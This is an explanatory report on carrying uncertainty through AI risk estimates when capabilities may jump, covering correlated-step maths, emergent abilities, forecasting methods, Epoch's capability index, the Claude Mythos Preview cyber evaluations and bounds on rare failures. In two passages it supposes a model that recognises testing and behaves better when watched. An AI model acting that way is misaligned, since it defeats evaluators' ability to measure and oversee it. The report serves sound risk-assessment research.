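# Carrying uncertainty through AI risk estimates when capabilities may jump

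## What it means to carry uncertainty through a risk estimate

An AI risk estimate is a judgement, usually numerical, of how likely AI systems are to cause some harm and how bad that harm would be. Governments increasingly want these estimates. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies signed at the Seoul summit in 2024 all recommend that developers of the most advanced systems assess large-scale risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that they leave the method largely undefined.

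An AI risk estimate combines quantities that nobody knows well: how capable a system is, how many people will try to misuse it, how often they will succeed, and how much damage will follow. Uncertainty propagation means working out how uncertainty in these inputs becomes uncertainty in the result, and nuclear engineers have done it for decades. AI complicates this because capabilities may jump, meaning that systems improve far more than the earlier trend predicted for that time. A jump can change most of the inputs at once. An analyst who multiplies sensible averages for each input may then be wrong by a factor of ten, even with no mistake in any single input.

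### The chain from hazard to harm

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building and risk estimation. A scenario is a chain of events that leads from a source of danger to a concrete harm. In a simple cyberattack scenario, a criminal gains access to an AI model, uses it to write a convincing message, gets into a company's network and shuts something down before the defenders react. To estimate the risk, analysts then assign the chain a likelihood and a severity. The approach goes back to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities using a logical diagram.

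The combining follows one rule. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives it as p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A): the chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second once the first has happened. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply it to AI with a three-part product:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

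A model's test score belongs near the start of this chain. Touzet and colleagues complain that most published attempts to estimate AI risk stop there, measuring a source of risk without estimating how likely harm is or how much harm there would be.

Each term in the product needs an estimate, which can be a point estimate or a distribution. A point estimate is a single number, such as "10% of these attacks succeed". A distribution gives the probabilities of different values, as in "the success rate is probably 10%, but there is one chance in ten that it is 80%". A point estimate can be reasonable and still leave out what matters most. Paté-Cornell insists that the extremes stay in the calculation even when their probabilities look small. She writes that people who left out a rare failure have sometimes defended themselves after the disaster by arguing that it had been too unlikely to consider.

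### Chance, ignorance and the contents of the model

Paté-Cornell uses a die to distinguish two basic kinds of uncertainty. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of 1/6 and only the result of the next throw is unknown. This is aleatory uncertainty, or chance variation. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are unknown, which is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge. More throws would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. Most of what makes AI risk hard to estimate is epistemic, since there is little history to learn from and developers cannot work out a system's behaviour from its design.

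The standard way to subdivide lack of knowledge also comes from the nuclear field. American reactor operators use probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), large models built from such chains, to support requests for licence changes. NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised March 2017) covers how to handle three gaps in these models.

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right values of a model's inputs, such as the failure rate of a pump or the share of fraudulent messages that fool someone. Analysts normally express it as a probability distribution for each input. A bare range ("between 5% and 30%") is easier to produce, but NRC notes that it is hard to propagate through a model because it doesn't show which values in the range are likely.

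Model uncertainty means not knowing whether the model has the right structure. It arises when analysts could represent something in several ways and none is clearly more correct. They usually pick one, then test whether another choice would change the decision. They can also weight the candidate models and average them, but the NRC describes this as not typical. The NRC concedes that the line between model and parameter uncertainty is blurred, since a large enough change in a parameter can amount to a different model.

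Completeness uncertainty means not knowing which routes to harm the model has left out. Some omissions are deliberate, and an analyst can put an upper limit on their effect by assuming the worst credible case. Others are routes that nobody has thought of. No calculation can cover those, so NRC relies on safety margins, several layers of defence and monitoring. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argue that risk models systematically underestimate the risk of outcomes such as the loss of a crew. The models treat the list of accident causes as complete, but for a new system the known causes may be a small fraction of the total.

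A capability jump can fall under any of these headings, depending on how the analyst set up the model. If the model has an input for "a jump occurs this year", uncertainty about its value is parameter uncertainty. If analysts disagree about whether progress follows a smooth curve, the uncertainty is about the model's structure. If the jump makes possible an attack that is missing from the list of scenarios, the estimate is incomplete, and widening the existing distributions will not fix that.

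### Monte Carlo simulation and Bayesian networks

Monte Carlo simulation is the usual way to carry distributions through a model. A computer draws a random value for each input from that input's distribution, calculates the result and repeats the process, typically thousands of times. The results form a distribution from which the analyst can read the average, the median or the worst 5%. The method works for models too complex to solve with algebra, and AI risk models already use it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, the distributions of total risk mostly widen as the assumed AI capability rises. But simulation can't correct faulty assumptions about the inputs. If the program draws each input separately, it treats them as independent, and when they are actually related, more runs will make the result more precise without correcting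 the error.

A Bayesian network links the variables in a risk estimate. It is a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows run from a variable to those that depend on it. Every node has a table with its probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Touzet and colleagues suggest a network in which the risk of an AI-enabled cyberattack depends jointly on the model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the weakness of the target. Evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others, including those that point to it. Somebody has to fill in the tables, however, and Jackson and colleagues warn that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated numbers for them. Touzet and colleagues add that the choice of arrows is a strong assumption that is difficult to check. Simpler methods avoid this work by treating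 the variables as independent or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues give as examples some models in the style of FAIR, a widely used framework for pricing cyber risk.

### Three steps and one jump

An example with illustrative numbers shows why that choice matters. An attack succeeds only if all three of its steps succeed. Each step has a 0.1 probability of success if AI capabilities stay on trend, and 0.8 if they jump. The analyst thinks a jump is 10% likely. Given whether a jump has happened, the steps succeed or fail independently of one another.

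One way to proceed is to average first. The average success rate of a step is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, and three such steps give 0.17³ = 0.0049, or about 0.5%. The other way is to follow the whole chain through each of the two worlds and average at the end:

0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.8³ = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.512 = 0.0521

The correct estimate is therefore about 5.2%, more than ten times the previous estimate. The scenario with the jump accounts for 0.0512 of the 0.0521, or 98% of the risk. An analyst who used the most likely value for each step, 0.1, would get 0.1%.

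The figure of 0.17 is correct for any one step, but multiplying the three figures is valid only if the success rates vary independently. If each step had its own independent 10% chance of a jump, all three would benefit together only once in a thousand cases instead of once in ten. Adding up the cases with no jump, one, two and three gives 0.000729 + 0.001944 + 0.001728 + 0.000512 = 0.004913, which is exactly 0.17³. The two methods agree when the jumps are independent, so the whole gap between them arises because one cause affects all three steps.

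Statisticians measure this joint movement by the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. For two uncertain factors X and Y, with E standing for the average,

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

For the first two steps of the attack, the product of the averages is 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.0289, and the covariance is 0.0441. The true average of the product is their sum, 0.073, so multiplying the averages leaves out the larger term. The covariance can also be negative. Touzet and colleagues mention that advances in AI might strengthen attacks and defences at the same time. If a jump raised the attacker's success rate from 0.1 to 0.8 but cut the share of intrusions that escape detection from 0.5 to 0.1 (again, illustrative numbers), multiplying the averages would give 7.8% instead of the correct 5.3%. Ignoring a common cause therefore underestimates risk when the cause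 pushes every factor towards harm, which is the natural assumption for the successive steps of one attack, but can overestimate it when the cause also strengthens defences.

Splitting the attack more finely makes matters worse. With the same illustrative probabilities, and a varying number of steps:

| Steps in the attack | Multiplying the averages | Averaging over the two worlds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
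| 1 | 17% | 17% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 7.3% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.49% | 5.2% | 11 |
| 4 | 0.084% | 4.1% | 49 |
| 5 | 0.014% | 3.3% | 231 |

This is awkward because breaking a scenario into small steps is otherwise good advice. Experts find it easier to judge one step than a whole catastrophe, and Wisakanto and colleagues make such decomposition a principle of their method. They also tell assessors to consider dependencies between steps. The product rule accounts for these by using the probability of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. In the example, success at step one raises the probability that the jump has happened from 10% to 47%, so the chance of success at step two, given success at step one, is 0.43. After two successes, the jump is 88% likely and the third step has a 0.71 chance of success. The product 0.17 × 0.43 × 0.71 gives the correct answer, 0.052. But an expert who is asked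 only "how likely is step two to succeed?" will answer 0.17, which is the probability when the outcome of step one is unknown, and the formula will not reveal the error.

A Bayesian network can represent the example with one node for the jump and an arrow from it to each step. A Monte Carlo simulation can do the same if it first draws whether the jump happens and then sets all three success rates accordingly. The chain has a 0.1% chance of success in 90% of the runs and a 51.2% chance in the other 10%, so no run gives a result close to the 5.2% average.

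Engineers faced this problem long before AI. Paté-Cornell's example is an earthquake, which shakes every part of a building at once, so backup systems fail together when they are needed. NRC describes a subtler form called the state-of-knowledge correlation. Two identical pumps may break down independently, but analysts estimate both failure rates from the same records, so if the records understate one rate, they understate the other too. Ignoring this correlation makes both the average risk and the spread around it too low. It can also remove scenarios from the model, because analysts commonly discard combinations of failures whose calculated frequency is negligible. An analyst who dropped every scenario below 1% would drop the three-step attack if it was estimated at 0.5%, even though the estimate should have been 5.2%.

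A correct average is not enough, because situations with the same average can call for different preparations. Suppose there are 100 separate attempts at the attack, all in the same world. The expected number of successes is 5.2. If each attempt independently had a 5.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 99.5%. But the 5.2% is an average over two possible worlds. In the first, which has a 90% probability, 100 attempts have less than a 10% chance of producing any success. In the second, which has a 10% probability, about half of them succeed. The overall chance of at least one success is therefore only 19%, but the bad case means around 51 successful attacks.

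For this reason, Touzet and colleagues recommend reporting more than a single number or curve. They reproduce Paté-Cornell's 1996 scale, which has six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 3, an analyst reports a point estimate. At level 4, the analyst draws a single curve showing how likely losses are to exceed each amount, which mixes chance and ignorance together. At level 5, the analyst draws several curves, and the distance between them shows how much is unknown. For the three-step attack, level 5 would mean drawing two curves and reporting their probabilities, 90% and 10%.

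The example also indicates where further research would be useful. Doubling the on-trend success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the estimate only from 5.2% to 5.8%, while doubling the probability of the jump raises it to 10.3%. Measuring today's success rates more precisely would therefore do little to improve the estimate.

### Jumps and emergent behaviours

Capability jumps and emergent behaviours are different kinds of surprise that are easy to confuse. In a capability jump, systems get much better, much sooner than the trend implied, at something people were already measuring. An emergent behaviour is one that was absent or unseen in smaller models or earlier tests and appears with scale, training or wide use. Either can happen without the other. A model might score far above the trend on a test of hacking skill while doing nothing unfamiliar, and another might begin to recognise when people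 are testing it, and act accordingly, with no unusual gain in its scores.

The difficulty with a jump is mostly in putting numbers on it. The model may well have a place for it, as the three-step example does, but the data come from before the jump, and a curve fitted to them will give a large departure almost no probability. The jump's probability, its size and its effect on each of the other inputs have to be estimated from a few precedents and from judgement, which means asking experts how often an attack would succeed with a system that none of them has seen. Testing gives limited help because, as Wisakanto and colleagues stress, it establishes only a lower bound on what a system can do. Failing to bring out a capability does not prove that it is missing. They criticise AI companies' safety frameworks on similar grounds, for comparing fixed milestones with abilities that a model can already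 demonstrate, which makes it hard to allow for a jump in advance.

A risk model may have no place for an emergent behaviour. Jackson and colleagues observe that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can broadly identify the ways a system fails before they start to calculate. That is reasonable for a valve, but not for a behaviour nobody has observed. An analyst can add a node marked "something new appears", but will have little idea what probabilities to put in its table or where to draw the arrows. Some emergent behaviours would also act as common causes. For example, if a model behaved better whenever it recognised a test, every input based on test results would be too low at the same time.

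Wisakanto and colleagues class both surprises as "known unknowns", risks that people are aware of but don't understand. This seems right for the general category, since people can expect something of the sort to happen. A particular emergent behaviour that no one has yet conceived of looks more like what they call an unknown unknown, for which they advise leaving ample buffer in the estimate. Their framework uses broad bands of likelihood instead of exact probabilities, which guards against false precision but does not settle how a jump should move several bands at once. They treat that as unfinished work, and their April 2025 paper called for structured protocols to carry uncertainty through an assessment while allowing for possible jumps and emergent behaviours. It also called for research into whether assessors could usefully report formal error bars instead of point estimates. They ranked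 ways to model correlated failures across several AI systems as the most crucial need.

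## How often AI capabilities have jumped

The estimate for the three-step attack used two invented numbers, a 10% chance of a jump and a rise in each step's success rate from 0.1 to 0.8 if the jump happens. An analyst could look for evidence to replace them in experiments on language models, the history of other technologies and trends in benchmark scores. These sources measure jumps in different units, and the oldest dispute about the evidence is whether some of the jumps were real.

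### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

As developers put more computation into training a language model, its average error at predicting text falls smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which performance did not improve smoothly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On short arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing at a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected its architecture or training objective, but Google's PaLM, a model of the same general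 type trained with about eight times the computation, later beat chance.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer, a steady improvement per token gives the following:

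| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The middle column is an exact-match score, which gives no credit for an answer with any mistake. It rises more than fivefold while the other two columns change in even steps.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sudden gains became gradual. Adding more test questions showed that even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the reported abilities were probably artefacts, but not that emergent abilities are impossible.

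Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement, but they considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which don't require the model to get a long answer exactly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports them on this point. It reports that on two multiple-choice exams, performance began to improve only once the model's training error had fallen below a certain level, even under continuous measures such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Scoring therefore explains many reported jumps but not all of them.

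### Whether a harm needs the whole task

For a risk estimate, an all-or-nothing measure of success may be the relevant one. An attacker who gets nine steps out of ten right and cannot repair the tenth has no working attack. If an attack has L steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of harm is p^L. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) notes that the quantity policymakers care about may be truly discontinuous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, adds that researchers may look for a smooth measure only after a jump on the natural one has surprised them.

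Some harms grow more gradually. In a mass fraud campaign, each additional convincing message does a little more damage, so harm grows roughly in line with the success rate per message. In attacks with many steps, retries can make the jump happen with weaker models. Suppose an attacker can try each of ten steps up to three times and the tries are independent. Raising the success rate per try from 0.4 to 0.6 then raises the chance of completing the attack from 9% to 52%. At 0.8 the chance is already 92%, so a further improvement to 0.95 adds little. An analyst who assumes that one mistake ends the attack may therefore expect the dangerous jump too late.

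The scoring argument can help analysts anticipate jumps. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes the whole sequence about once in a thousand attempts, so a test with 100 attempts will most likely record no successes. A test of the separate steps would show 50% accuracy, and an analyst could then predict the steep rise in completed sequences.

### Identical training runs with different results

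Training starts from random numbers set by a random seed, so two runs can have the same design, size and data and differ only in the seed. In most studies of scaling, researchers train one model at each size, so they can't tell whether a difference between models comes from size or chance.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition using 200 random seeds at each model size, then tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, models that could do the longer sums and models that mostly could not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once success became more likely than failure. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error. There was also a real threshold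 below which no run succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most runs did.

They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of ordinary language models, after randomly resetting part of each model and retraining 80 copies. On one mix of training data, some copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero on a multiple-choice exam and others scored 25% or more, while copies of a model three times larger consistently scored around 25% or higher. This is weaker evidence for sudden gains in skill, because the low-scoring copies had failed to learn the answer format.

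In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed complete training runs instead, using ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, an open family of models with saved copies from throughout training. Some of the smaller models never succeeded at a simple repetition task, while all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The ability appeared abruptly, at different times for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. It appeared at the same time as the model learned which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the last saved copy without the ability, most of the ability appeared.

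If this carries over to the largest models, an analyst should treat whether a model has an ability as a random event that becomes more likely with scale. Developers rarely train a frontier model twice, so one model's failure at a task is weak evidence about the next model of the same size. As in the three-step attack, averaging over the possible outcomes can give a success rate that no actual model has. However, the experiments used small or partly retrained models and narrow tasks, and random variation may matter less for broad abilities that combine many such skills.

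### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when models that were still guessing at a task would start to succeed. Finetuning the models, or training them further on examples of the task, made the ability appear in weaker models, and using more examples made it appear in weaker models still. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it to almost no examples, which gave a probability distribution for the point where the ability would appear without finetuning.

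On two standard benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics, the method worked with models that had used about a quarter of the training computation needed for success. On two others, it worked only with models that had used at least about half. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, the method would give about a year's warning on the first two benchmarks and six months' warning on the others. For a harder programming benchmark, Snell and colleagues predicted that models would succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to test the prediction.

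Another approach is to look inside the model for signs that an ability is about to appear. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with the same configuration. An attention pattern formed before the models learned to continue repeated sequences, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the runs gained that ability (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning was about 15% of the training run. In a specially designed language, however, the same signal gave false alarms in all ten runs where the ability could not develop, and Howe had to add a second condition to remove them.

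Both methods require someone to name the ability first, and Howe's also needs a known precursor. They can narrow the distribution for an input already in a risk model, but they will not reveal a route to harm that is missing from the model.

### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

Shah and colleagues rely on "approximate continuity", the claim that general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as computation, data and research effort increase. They don't claim that capabilities improve smoothly over calendar time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, research effort could surge, and capabilities could improve much faster than their trend over time while still following their trend relative to inputs. Most risk estimates cover a period such as the next year, so even if Shah and colleagues are right, an analyst has to allow for a sudden increase in the inputs.

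They also accept that some surprises will happen. Their strategy can tolerate jumps that are rare enough to handle at reasonable expense, stay within a narrow area, and do not take a model from incapable to reliable in one step. Narrowness matters because a model that suddenly excels at one part of a complex plan may still fail at the others.

They expect few large jumps because, they argue, when thousands of researchers work on a problem, they divide it into parts. A breakthrough in one part either leaves the others as bottlenecks or is one contribution among many, so overall progress stays fairly smooth. They also cite historical evidence from AI Impacts, a research group that searched for jumps in other technologies.

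The evidence from AI itself is strongest for broad averages. Shah and colleagues cite work by Owen, who extrapolated scores on two wide-ranging benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computation with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted average error on 17 tasks to within one point from models with a twentieth of the computation. Single tasks are less predictable, but most reported jumps on them are below 50 points. Shah and colleagues found only a few that went from chance to above 90%, and their two examples each involved a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training computation, a gap wide enough that a gradual rise can look like a jump.

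These results support continuity in the sense that Shah and colleagues need, but an error of 20 points would be serious in a risk model. In the ten-token example, a 15-point gain in per-token accuracy raised the chance of complete success from 11% to 60%.

Shah and colleagues find one objection to expecting smooth progress most compelling, which is that some level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once, just as prompting a model to reason step by step helps only above a certain size. They answer that this size is where step-by-step prompting starts to outperform ordinary prompting, and that average performance with step-by-step reasoning still improves smoothly with scale. They add that other technologies also have thresholds but rarely jump, so much of their argument rests on the historical record. They are less reassuring about new ways of using existing models. If outsiders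 discovered a technique that greatly improved a model already on the market, many users would gain abilities that had never been tested for safety.

### How well the historical record fits

AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress to some measure. The fuller account, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, covers 38 trends and counts 88 jumps of at least ten years. If, for illustration, each trend covered 100 years on average, the rates would be about 0.3% per trend per year for jumps of more than a century and 2.3% for jumps of at least ten years.

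These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts mostly chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gave a higher estimate, with 32% of technologies showing a large discontinuity. In response, AI Impacts said that three of seven overlapping cases had proved discontinuous, but that some of the categories were as broad as robotics. A category can contain many trends and only one jump, so the rate for a single trend must be much lower.

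The record could also make AI risk look lower than it is. It counts only jumps worth at least ten years of progress on trend, so it would leave out a system one year ahead of trend, even though such a system could leave defenders badly unprepared. The jumps are also unevenly spread, with 17 of the 88 coming from two measures of the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships. A navy builds such ships one at a time, and each can be much bigger than the last. Frontier AI models also come from a small number of very expensive projects, so the warships are a closer comparison than a technology that many firms improve a little every month.

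Historical rates of jumps are least informative about abilities that no system has yet. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes cases where a measure rises above zero for the first time. This happens once for every measure that starts at zero, whereas jumps in an established trend are rare. The first appearance of an ability that today's models lack would be one of these excluded cases, so the low rate of jumps in existing trends is no reason to think the ability will stay absent.

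### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An analyst checking whether a new model is ahead of trend needs a scale that remains useful after models reach the top of individual benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to provide one. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks and infers their relative difficulty from models tested on several of them. The approach comes from educational testing, where students may take different exams.

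Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula. For a model with capability C and a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, with ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement could look like steady progress on WeirdML and a jump on ARC-AGI. The index is designed to separate changes in capability from the effect of a benchmark's slope.

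Epoch AI estimates model capabilities together with benchmark difficulties and slopes. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports a 90% interval for every other model. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the trend over time is a separate calculation with its own assumptions.

The intervals on the Epoch Capabilities Index cover parameter uncertainty, but not model uncertainty about whether one number can describe an AI model's capability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues for four dimensions of skill instead. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can get a low index despite great ability in its own field, so a jump confined to one dangerous skill might barely move the general index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method,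 also presents it as a way to detect rapid acceleration. Anthropic adapted the index in 2026 to track its own models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. It said the model was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two claims separately. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a version of the index and compared each model with a straight-line trend from early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

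The jump was easy to miss at first because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several benchmarks were so easy that they didn't separate the strongest models. A baseline with a curved trend or a different starting date would also give a different figure for the size of the lead.

Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

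The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview and saw a larger gain on multi-step attacks than on single challenges. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the result as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Modest gains at each step would produce a larger gain on multi-step attacks, as in the ten-token example, but the result does not prove that they did.

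Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend also depends on which trend is meant. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it did not, given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to increase size was effectively a break. On that reading, Mythos Preview fits Shah and colleagues' claim about inputs but was still a capability jump when measured against calendar time.

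The common-cause calculation's 5.2% estimate for the three-step attack assumes that the jump helps with every step. If the jump raised only two of the three success rates, the estimate would be 0.7%, and if it raised only one, under 0.2%. An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and Mythos Preview showed a clear gain only in exploiting flaws. Analysts therefore need a distribution for the number of inputs a jump affects as well as one for its size.

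### Frequencies and sizes for a risk model

Epoch AI's cyber trend covers roughly 15 months and includes one clear jump, which is too little data to estimate precisely how often jumps occur. If jumps arrive at random at a constant rate, the 90% confidence interval runs from one every 24 years to nearly four a year. That range is biased upward because Epoch AI studied this period after a striking model had appeared.

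| Kind of jump | Size | Frequency that the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Established trend in any technology | More than 100 years of earlier progress | About 0.3% a year per trend, assuming 100-year trends |
| Established trend in any technology | At least 10 years of earlier progress | About 2.3% a year per trend, on the same assumption |
| One AI task, between model sizes | Usually below 50 percentage points | Chance to above 90% in only a few known cases |
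| Exploiting software flaws | 7 months ahead of trend (3 to 13) | Between 4% and 98% a year |

A narrow jump equal to several months of progress is thus an ordinary possibility that a one-year risk estimate should include. An analyst can represent it by setting the affected inputs to the values the trend would have reached three to thirteen months later. But the rise from 0.1 to 0.8 in the three-step attack is larger than most recorded jumps on a single task, and applying it to every step is even more extreme.

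Evidence is scarcest for the jump that would matter most, a lead of a year or more across most abilities. Such a jump is too small for AI Impacts to have counted and too broad for a cyber index to measure. Annual probabilities of 1% and 10% would both be defensible. In the three-step attack, the first gives an estimate of 0.6% and the second gives 5.2%.

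## Estimating behaviours that do not appear in testing

When a behaviour has never appeared in testing, analysts have no events to count, as they do for past jumps, but they still have to give it a probability. Entering 0% would remove every scenario that depends on the behaviour, so the estimate has to start from how much a clean test rules out.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of all other uses. The probability of n trials with no failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

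(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 10,000 clean trials the bound is 0.0003, so a billion uses could still produce about 300,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean trials.

The bound gives only an upper limit on p, but a Monte Carlo simulation needs a probability distribution for p. An analyst who considered every value of p equally likely before the test would now expect a failure rate of about 1/n, or 100,000 failures in a billion uses. One who considered very low rates more likely would expect far fewer, and the clean test is compatible with both views.

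The trials also have to be independent. If 10,000 trials consist of 100 prompts with 100 answers each, and each prompt either always causes the failure or never does, the repeated answers add no information and the test has only 100 independent trials. The bound is then 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses.

Developers still report failure rates of zero. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) object that "zero is not a rate". For example, they cite a safety study that found no misgrading by an OpenAI model in 2,800 runs, which leaves an upper bound of about 0.1% on the misgrading rate.

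Sampling the same prompt many times can reveal failures that do not appear in a single answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

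### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass-or-fail test discards information about how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that information to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

They begin by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate this by sampling many answers or, if they are looking for one exact wording, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives to each token. They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

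ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Higher scores mean greater risk. The next step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a shorter record. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the share S(ψ) of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

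ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test; a is negative because higher scores are rarer. In a deployment with n queries, the riskiest one should score about as high as the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives that score, Q(n), and reversing the conversion turns it back into a probability:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q(n)))

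(Jones and colleagues print the sign before b the other way round, which does not follow from their own preceding line.)

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−3. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the straight-line pattern holds, it shrinks by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 at 10,000 queries and 1.69 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would cause the behaviour about 2% of the time, and the riskiest of 100 million about 19% of the time.

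The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The other is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure. With 10,000 queries that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, it is 63%.

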